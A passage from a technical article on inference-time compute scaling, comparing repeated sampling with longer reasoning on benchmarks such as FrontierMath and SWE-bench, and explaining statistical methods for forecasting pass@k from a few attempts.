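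With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, one round of Reset-and-Discard solved 81% of the problems, while solving to completion solved 34% with the same number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard reached the same success rates with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts and 18 to 38 times less money, based on coding-agent runs that Brown and colleagues had released.

Solving to completion is a weak baseline, though, because few people would spend an unlimited budget on one hard problem. The evaluators in the earlier experiments made a fixed number of attempts at every problem. Compared with that practice, Reset-and-Discard saves only the attempts at problems already solved. On Epoch's figures, dropping the solved problems before each doubling would have cut the total from 9,280 attempts to 5,473, or by 41%, and the last four problems would still have received 640 attempts each. The final score would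 have been the same, since n rounds solve exactly the problems that n attempts at each would have solved.

The rule also needs a verifier to decide which problems to drop. *More Bang for the Buck* proves that the rule remains the best way to allocate independent attempts as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This doesn't guarantee that the accepted answers are right. If the verifier accepts a few percent of wrong answers, then after enough rounds it will have accepted a wrong answer to most of the hard problems, and the rule will have dropped them.

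Reset-and-Discard also gives up some of the speed of parallel attempts. If one attempt takes half an hour, 32 attempts run in parallel take about as long as the slowest one. Moving on after every attempt means waiting for each round's results, so 32 rounds take 16 hours, even if all the problems in a round run in parallel. Batches that double in size are a good compromise. Batches of 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts per unsolved problem need six waits, or about three hours, and give the 5,473 figure above. Running one attempt at a time would have used about 5,400.

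Longer reasoning can't run in parallel the way separate attempts can, because each step depends on the one before it. A user who chooses one long run over many short ones therefore waits longer, even if both use the same number of tokens.

### The 2024 comparisons

OpenAI drew wide attention to both repeated sampling and longer reasoning when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its post *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported results on that year's AIME, a 15-question exam used in selecting the US mathematics olympiad team. GPT-4o averaged 12% on the exam.

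| Attempts per question | How o1's answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice needed | 74% (11.1 of 15) |
| 64 | Most common answer | 83% (12.5 of 15) |
| 1,000 | Learned scoring function | 93% (13.9 of 15) |

These scores measure the accuracy of the selected answer, not pass@k. Each step added 1.4 correct answers per exam. The first step took 945 extra attempts, or 675 per additional correct answer, and the second took 14,040, or about 10,000 per additional correct answer. The selection method changed between the two steps, so the three scores don't lie on one curve. Voting alone might have stopped improving well before 1,000 attempts.

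The announcement also charted o1's accuracy with a single attempt as it spent more compute on reasoning. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute, as *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post, describes. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay published by the research organization Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that many people were excited because they had misread such charts. Each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor, even though a straight line on a logarithmic axis looks like steady progress. The compute needed for more attempts grows similarly.

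Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared more attempts with longer reasoning by splitting a fixed number of answers between independent attempts and chains of revisions. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH problems, and trained it to revise its earlier answers because it could not usefully correct itself without this training. Long chains did best on easy questions, and a mixture did best on harder ones. On the hardest questions, nothing helped much.

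When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so Snell and colleagues chose the best answer from anywhere in the chain. Adjusting the split between parallel attempts and revisions to each question's difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. They didn't count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took many attempts.

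AIME questions are no longer hard for the best models, which now solve most of the much harder FrontierMath problems in one run. Reinforcement learning now trains models to check and revise their work within a single attempt, so they no longer need a separately trained reviser. An attempt may also run to millions of tokens, most of them for tool use.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

The most direct comparison on recent models is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers ran five benchmarks on six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

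Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. For each task, the software reported whether each answer was right in five runs and only confirmed receipt in another five.

To compare depth with breadth, McFadyen and colleagues took a total budget and calculated two success rates from the recorded runs. One was for a single run that could use the whole budget. The other was for ten runs, each cut off at a tenth of it, with the task counted as solved if any run had submitted a right answer by then. These are the averages over the six models:

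| Benchmark | Total token budget | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Difference | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
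| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

Parallel runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where the model answers without tools. They helped least on the three benchmarks that give the model a working environment where files and results persist between steps, because each fresh run has to rebuild everything the last one had set up. Below the budgets in the last column, one deep run did better than parallel runs.

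The HealthBench figure probably overstates the benefit. Another model grades the answers on a continuous scale, and McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above the median of 0.38 as a success. The grader's scores typically differed from those of two stronger graders by 0.24 in either direction. Such errors don't cancel when one success in ten attempts is enough, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel on average. With errors of that size, an answer that deserves 0.20 would pass 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The errors clustered on particular questions, which reduces the effect. This is not a concern on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

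Five runs in every set of ten also received feedback, which a user without an answer key could not get. This matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Part of the 18.9-point gain may come from the runs with feedback.

On FrontierMath, one longer run and several shorter runs gave similar gains for the same tenfold increase in tokens. A single run of 1 million tokens solved about 51% of problems on average. Raising its budget to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, while making ten 1-million-token runs added about 14.5 points, raising the share solved to 65.3%. The 2.8-point difference amounts to two of the 72 combinations of problem and model (12 problems and six models), which is too few to tell which approach is better.

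If a long run solves a given problem 62.5% of the time, ten short runs are more likely to solve it at least once as long as each succeeds more than 9.3% of the time. On FrontierMath, short runs succeeded 51% of the time on average, but ten of them barely beat one long run because their successes were concentrated on problems they nearly always solved. Further runs on those problems added little, and on many of the others a short run had almost no chance. GPT-5's 32 runs showed the same pattern.

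### Newer models gain less from parallel runs

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the token budget across several runs. When the six models were compared in pairs, the newer one gained less in 13 of 15 pairs on TerminalBench and 10 of 15 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all solved fewer problems with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million. With only six models per benchmark, each result is weak evidence on its own.

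McFadyen and colleagues' other results suggest a reason. They split each model's progress into reach (which tasks it can solve in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Reach grew on every benchmark and reliability on all but HealthBench, while efficiency improved less consistently. A more reliable model needs a second try less often. Newer models also solve harder tasks that take long runs, and splitting the budget across several attempts cuts those runs short.

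In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's findings, the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human takes, both on 211 software tasks and on 78 cybersecurity tasks. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only in runs of more than 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

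Whether a problem is unreachable depends on the length of each attempt. If a task takes at least 5 million tokens, no number of 1-million-token attempts will solve it, but the same model may solve it half the time with 10-million-token attempts. A plateau in pass@k therefore applies only to the attempt length at which it was measured.

Test results also depend on the token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity task that current frontier models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The older models AISI tested gained much less from larger budgets.

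A token budget is also an awkward measure of equal compute. AISI counts every token the model reads or writes, and an agent rereads its whole history at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a budget of 1 million allows about 31 steps and a budget of 4 million about 63, so four times the tokens allow only twice the steps. Splitting a budget across several runs therefore gives more steps in total, at least until the software starts to summarize the history. The token count also doesn't match the actual computation, because servers store the parts of the history they have already processed and can reuse them with little computation.

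Many runs didn't use their full budgets because the software ended a run once the model had submitted the same answer three times. On four of the five benchmarks, 92 to 100% of the runs without feedback ended this way. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens. Starting afresh may help partly because it breaks this repetition.

### When longer runs make things worse

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, February 2026) reported less encouraging results for long runs. The study tested ten models on 496 tasks in web search, programming, reasoning and office-style tool use, with every tool available for every task. When an agent tried to stop, the software told it to continue until the conversation reached a set length. As that length increased, accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from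 the start. Individual tasks also switched between solved and unsolved.

To locate the plateau, they compared the same tasks at neighboring budgets and tested whether the average gain was larger than chance would explain. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, gains were significant up to a conversation length of 112,000 tokens, but extending it to 128,000 brought no significant gain. Summarizing the history before each turn, or having GPT-5 criticize the work, raised accuracy, but it still leveled off.

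AISI's curves kept rising to millions of tokens, but the two studies conflict less than this suggests. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any answer it submitted was right, so their curves can't fall. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a right answer once they had it. Li, Ming and colleagues scored only the final outcome, and an agent told to keep going after finding the right answer may abandon it. They also measured budget as the length of one conversation, while AISI counted all tokens read and written over hundreds of steps. The models they tested date from 2025, and AISI found that models released after that year benefited most from long runs.

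Running four parallel attempts instead of one raised pass@k by about half on average, but the accuracy of the answers the agents then chose lagged behind, and in some cases choosing from more attempts gave worse results. Li, Ming and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was usually a worse judge of the attempts than the model that had written them, perhaps because a model can follow its own reasoning more easily. That comparison is doubtful because they scored the self-judgments only on correct attempts, so a judge that accepted every attempt would have scored perfectly.

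Longer reasoning therefore also has a selection problem. In a long run, the agent has to recognize a right answer and stop, much as a user with 100 attempts has to recognize the right one among them. Tests that the agent can run itself help in both cases, which may be why long runs have worked best in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity.

### How far more inference compute can go

Researchers disagree about how much further AI systems can improve by using more compute at test time. Tillman's essay for Forethought, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), distinguishes methods by whether they keep working beyond the amount of compute the model used per task in training. For example, a model trained on reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens might stop improving at that length, or it might continue to improve at 1 million or 1 billion tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks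 early reasoning models such as o1 lacked this ability, and that companies have begun to master it only within the last year.

Tillman measures it from a point N, set so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks using no more than N each. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If a model gained 10 points per tenfold increase up to N and gains 5 points from N to 10N, the slope is 0.5. He expects the ceiling to be extremely high or absent in many cases.

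AISI's results fit this in part. Newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. This roughly matches Tillman's expectation that ceilings are higher where a model can easily recognize partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. The results can't establish that models extrapolate to runs longer than those they trained on, because only the companies know how much compute their models used per task in training. A newer model may do better on long runs because it trained on longer ones. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the largest useful budget and the scores at every budget rise over time, but that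 the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

Repeated sampling doesn't depend on this kind of extrapolation, because every attempt can stay within the length the model trained on, however many there are. Its success rate is limited by the share of problems that no attempt of that length can solve.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical that very large numbers of agents would bring large gains (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, October 2026). If the agents are independent copies working on the same problem, the evidence from repeated sampling applies directly. A million attempts is about 20 doublings. GPT-5's fifth doubling on FrontierMath added only four solved problems out of 290, and a simple extrapolation levels off at about 50%, so the remaining 15 doublings would add little.

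On a benchmark without unreachable problems, by contrast, a million attempts would reduce the shortfall to less than 1% of its starting value if it followed a power law with b = 0.35 from the first attempt. The system would still need to pick out a correct attempt, which would take a verifier that wrongly accepts fewer than about one in a million incorrect ones. So for independent copies, Naam's doubt is well founded wherever there is no near-perfect verifier. Where there is one, whether the doubt holds depends on how many problems are unreachable.

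Unlike independent attempts, agents that divide up a task, share partial results and check each other may together do work that is too long for any one of them. None of the experiments above tests this. Tillman counts the number of agents among the quantities that systems can be trained to use well, and expects such systems to raise the ceiling.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that if inference scaling continues, its effect on governance will depend on where the additional compute goes. If companies spend it when users run the model, rules based on training compute, such as the threshold of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, become a poor guide to what a model can do. Stolen or openly released model weights also become less useful to someone who can't afford to run them at scale. And if the first AI to match human workers is expensive to run,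 its arrival will change the economy less abruptly. If companies instead spend the compute inside training, for example by having a model use a lot of compute to produce answers that its successor learns to give with much less, Ord thinks the effects are harder to predict and could include a form of self-improvement.

MIRI estimates that making up for ten times less training compute takes about 25 times more inference compute. A developer could stay below a training-compute threshold and make up for it by using more inference compute on every task. But models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best results still needed both kinds of compute. METR similarly notes that new models reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached, however much was spent on running it. More attempts are a particularly poor way around a threshold on hard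 problems, because the compute needed for each additional solved problem rises so steeply.

Whether the cost is too high also depends on the size of the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that spending per task can rise because models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or because they use more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI less economical. AISI's finding that the tokens needed rise roughly in proportion to human working time suggests that much of the growth in long runs comes from larger tasks. In one case AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens on rebuilding a piece of software and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

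GPT-5's last runs on FrontierMath belong to the second kind. They used up to 1.16 billion tokens for each additional problem, about as much as that software project. A FrontierMath problem typically takes a specialist hours or days.

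## Forecasting success at many attempts from a few

Measuring pass@10,000 directly on the 290 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would take 2.9 million attempts. With a limit of a million tokens per attempt, that could require up to 2.9 trillion tokens. An evaluator who can pay for only 10 to 100 attempts per problem has to forecast the rest of the curve from the number of attempts and successes on each problem. Forecasting methods differ mainly in what they assume about the problems with no successes.

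### Extending a straight line

The simplest method is to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts made, plot the estimates on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line by least squares (minimizing the sum of squared errors), and extend the line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues point out four faults in this method.

The plotted points all come from the same attempts, which violates the least-squares assumption that they are independent. For any problem with both successes and failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k, so a hundred points contain no more information than that problem's count of successes.

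Least squares also gives every point the same weight, although some are much noisier than others. If a problem has a success rate of 1% and the evaluator makes 100 attempts, the typical error is about 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100.

Some benchmarks don't follow a power law at all. On those that do, the power law holds only at large numbers of attempts, which a small sample may not reach. Suppose the shortfall from 100% success after k attempts is 0.9 · k^(−0.5) + 0.1 · k^(−0.1). The first term is larger up to 100 attempts, but the second is larger by 10,000. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 100 attempts forecasts a shortfall of 2.3% at 10,000 attempts, but the true shortfall is 4.9%.

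Kazdan and colleagues tested a straight-line fit of the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. Its forecasts can exceed 100%, and often did, so the researchers capped them there. Brown and colleagues' formula, exp(a · k^b), cannot exceed 100% when a is negative, so it would have been a stronger baseline. Its forecasts can still be far off, and on MiniF2F-MATH the error was 19 points.

### Fitting the spread of success rates

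The hardest problems determine the end of the curve, so Schaeffer and colleagues forecast it from the distribution of success rates across problems. They sort the problems into bins by the share of attempts that succeeded. Problems with no successes go into a bin running from zero to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts at each problem. They fit a smooth distribution, such as a Beta distribution rescaled to a different maximum, by making the observed bin counts as likely as possible. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution, where p is a problem's success rate, gives pass@k for any k.

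They tested the method on artificial data with a known exponent, using 64 or 128 problems and varying the number of attempts. Its relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. But they drew the artificial success rates from Beta distributions, which is close to what the method assumes. On real data they compared the two methods only using all the attempts, which doesn't test forecasting.

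Kazdan and colleagues found that this method underestimates pass@k at large k. When they tested it on success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, it put far too much weight near zero. One weakness is that it treats the observed share of successes as the true success rate, although a problem with no successes in ten attempts could easily have a success rate of 5%.

Their own method works with the counts directly. If success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance of exactly s successes in n attempts at a problem is

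C(n, s) · B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x) · Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. A computer searches for the α and β that make the product of these chances over all problems as large as possible. For example, the chance of no successes in ten attempts is 9% if α and β are both 1, and 41% if α = 0.29 and β = 0.79. A benchmark on which 40% of the problems have no successes after ten attempts therefore favors the second pair. The forecast is then

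pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

They also changed how attempts are allocated, giving each new one to the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. They did this because easy problems hardly affect pass@k at large k. In a simplified version of the estimate, the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), where p is the problem's success rate. For k = 1,000, a problem with a success rate of 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a success rate of 1%. The beta-binomial fit still works when problems have different numbers of attempts, but the other two methods need equal numbers.

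### The test against 10,000 real attempts

Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasting methods on the recorded results of Brown and colleagues' experiments and of the jailbreaking experiments, which include 10,000 attempts at each problem. They gave each method a small part of these results, had it forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the values from the full results. In their main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, fewer than 100 per problem. The beta-binomial method's forecasts were the closest across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was about a third as large.

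The table gives the exact root-mean-square error, in percentage points, of each method's forecast of pass@1,000 on an artificial benchmark of 64 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The methods had four attempts per problem on average.

| Method | Equal attempts at each problem | Hardest problems first |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues' fit | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

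This is an easy case for the beta-binomial fit, because an even spread of success rates is a Beta distribution. The true pass@1,000 averages 99.9%, so an evaluator who always answered 100% would have done about as well. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues had trouble separating the benefit of the new allocation from the benefit of the new fit.

### A fit by hand

A simpler version of the beta-binomial fit needs only two numbers, the average success rate s and the correlation r between two attempts at the same problem. Bay and Yearick give the relations s = α / (α + β) and r = 1 / (α + β + 1), which rearrange to

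α + β = 1/r − 1 and α = s · (1/r − 1)

Epoch's first two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath are enough for an example. Pass@1 was 29.3% and pass@2 was 34.8%, so both runs solved 2 × 29.3 − 34.8 = 23.8% of the problems. If all problems were equally hard, that share would be 0.293², or 8.6%. The correlation is the difference between the two shares divided by s(1 − s), which gives 0.152 / 0.207 = 0.73. Then α is 0.11 and β is 0.26, and the forecast is:

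| Runs | Forecast from the first two runs | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| 8 | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 51.9% | 46.2% |

The forecast is good at 4 runs but almost 6 percentage points too high at 32 runs. It would reach 67% at 1,000 runs, while Epoch's extrapolation levels off below 50%.

On MATH the same shortcut underestimates success instead. Bay and Yearick's figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, s = 0.27 and r = 0.48, give forecasts of 79% at 100 attempts and 94.5% at 10,000, while Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% and 98.4%. An error of about four points is small for a forecast that uses two numbers, but at 10,000 attempts the forecast failure rate of 5.5% is more than three times the measured 1.6%.

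### Unreachable problems

The GPT-5 forecast is too high partly because every Beta distribution gives a success curve that approaches 100%, which GPT-5 could not reach on FrontierMath because some of the answer keys were wrong.

Kazdan and colleagues describe a simple case of this. Half the problems have a success rate of 30% and the other half are impossible, so pass@k levels off at 50%. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at every problem and gets exactly the expected results. The best-fitting Beta distribution has α ≈ 0.19 and β ≈ 1.4. These are its forecasts, next to those of the straight line on logarithmic axes:

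| Attempts | True pass@k | Straight line | Beta-binomial fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 88% | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it also fits a smooth distribution with no separate group for problems whose success rate is zero. An evaluator would have some warning, because both fits in the table are already too high at 100 attempts, where the evaluator can measure the true value directly.

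Giving more attempts to the hardest problems helps here. Each solvable problem succeeds after about three attempts, so almost all the remaining attempts go to the impossible ones. In Kazdan and colleagues' simulation, this made the forecast of pass@1,000 quickly approach the true value as the budget grew. With the same number of attempts on every problem, the forecast stayed too high for much longer. They also tried adding a separate group of problems with a success rate of exactly zero, but the size of that group is hard to estimate from failed attempts alone.

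Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that large developers need pass@k estimates for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the study covered.

### Ten thousand attempts that count as two

Estimating a benchmark's average accuracy takes far fewer attempts than estimating its success rate at many attempts. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics for samples whose members resemble each other. Interviewing ten people from one household, for example, reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers. Attempts at one problem also resemble each other, so ten attempts at one problem reveal less about average accuracy than one attempt at each of ten problems.

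The correlation r is 0 if all problems are equally hard and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. Attempts at a given problem are independent, but a success suggests that the problem is easy, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed. Bay and Yearick measured a different correlation, between attempts in the same session, and found it to be near zero.

With n attempts at one randomly chosen problem, the variance of the number of successes is the sum of n variances, each s(1 − s), and n(n − 1) covariances, each r · s(1 − s). The total is n · s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1)r], whereas independent attempts at n different problems would give n · s(1 − s). So n attempts at one problem are worth only

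n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

attempts at separate problems. As n grows, this approaches 1/r. Bay and Yearick calculated r from Brown and colleagues' data:

| Model and benchmark | Correlation r | What 10,000 attempts per problem are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH | 0.61 | 1.6 |

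For the 8B model on 128 MATH problems, the standard error of the average single-attempt success rate is 3.9 percentage points with one attempt per problem, 2.9 with ten and 2.7 with 10,000. One attempt at each of 256 problems gives a standard error of 2.8 points, about the same as 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems.

The formula applies when the problems represent a larger pool, such as all competition mathematics. If an evaluator cares only about the score on those 128 problems, more attempts keep reducing the standard error, from 2.8 points with one attempt per problem to 0.3 with 100.

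Estimating pass@10,000 still takes many attempts. It depends on problems with success rates near one in 10,000, and 100 attempts at such a problem produce no successes 99% of the time, so it usually can't be distinguished from an impossible one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 30,000 attempts. A small benchmark also has few such problems, so the estimate needs more problems as well as more attempts.

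An evaluator can use far fewer attempts by dropping each problem after its first success, as Reset-and-Discard does. On Brown and colleagues' fitted MATH curve for the 8B model, this would take a little over 400 attempts per problem on average instead of 10,000. The result is noisier, because each problem contributes only a yes or no, but the method requires no assumption about the tail. The same statistics apply to rare unwanted outputs, which a test of a few thousand attempts can easily miss but which will still occur when millions of people use a model.

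### From pass@k today to single-attempt accuracy tomorrow

A different kind of forecast uses a current model's pass@k to predict how often a later model will succeed on its first attempt. One reason to expect a link is that reinforcement learning needs at least one successful attempt at a problem to learn from. With 64 practice attempts, a problem with a success rate of 1% produces a success 47% of the time, and one with a success rate of 0.01% does so less than 1% of the time. Once training raises a low success rate a little, later rounds have more successes to learn from, so rare successes can become reliable. If a benchmark's problems are not in the training data, this argument holds only if similar problems are.

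van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested a related forecast, from small models to larger ones in the same family. Small models often score near zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend. The researchers therefore made the benchmarks easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. They fitted one formula to accuracy as a function of model size and the amount of help, then used it to forecast the largest model's accuracy with no help. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary method used two small Qwen2.5 models to forecast nearly 100% for the 32B model, which actually scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

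They then treated extra attempts as a form of help, counting each doubling of k as one more unit. Small models' pass@k generally gave better forecasts of a larger model's single-attempt accuracy than single-attempt scores alone, but worse forecasts than hints did.

They also prove that an easier version of a benchmark cannot improve a forecast if its score depends only on the original accuracy, p. If all problems were equally hard, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k for every problem and so would not improve the forecast. It helps because models with the same average accuracy can differ in how their successes are spread across problems. Hints also help by raising the score of a model that would otherwise fail in every attempt that is practical to run.

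Pass@k and average accuracy can also rank models differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven weak models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement between the two rankings fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50. On AIME, the two rankings were identical up to k = 50.

### Epoch's expectation for FrontierMath

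In October 2025, Epoch AI expected a model to reach about 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The best single-run score at the time was 29%. The 70% came from a separate projection, but Epoch found it believable because models had together already solved 57% of the problems at least once across all their runs. A model that solved those problems reliably would close most of the gap between 29% and 70%.

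The later scores mix two sets of tiers and two versions of the benchmark, the original and the one that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.

| Model, one run | Version | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | Original | 29% | |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Original | | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
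| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | | 97.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds the last score to 98%, while a Chinese news report, *Just Now, GPT-6 Astra Has Arrived!* (Li, 2026), gives 97.6%. The score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4.

On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 passed 70% with more than two weeks of the half-year left. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the original version is well short of that, but the fatal errors that Epoch AI flagged in May 2026 may have capped scores there at about 67%. Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, so its 70% amounted to roughly 78% of the sound ones, which Claude Fable 5's 87% also exceeds. The expectation about mathematical ability was right, and if anything too cautious.

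This is only weak evidence for forecasting from pass@k, since the 70% did not come from pass@k. Epoch proposed a more direct check of whether later gains come from problems that earlier models had already solved at least once. The Tier 4 results allow a version of this check. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved and 4 of the other 35. One earlier success was thus a strong sign that the newer model would solve a problem in a single run. Part of this pattern would appear even if training had no effect, because some problems are easier for every model and faulty ones are impossible for all.

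The earlier successes were much less predictive over a longer period. Epoch AI had counted only nine solved Tier 4 problems in October 2025, and better models later solved most of the other 39 without any corrections to the problems.
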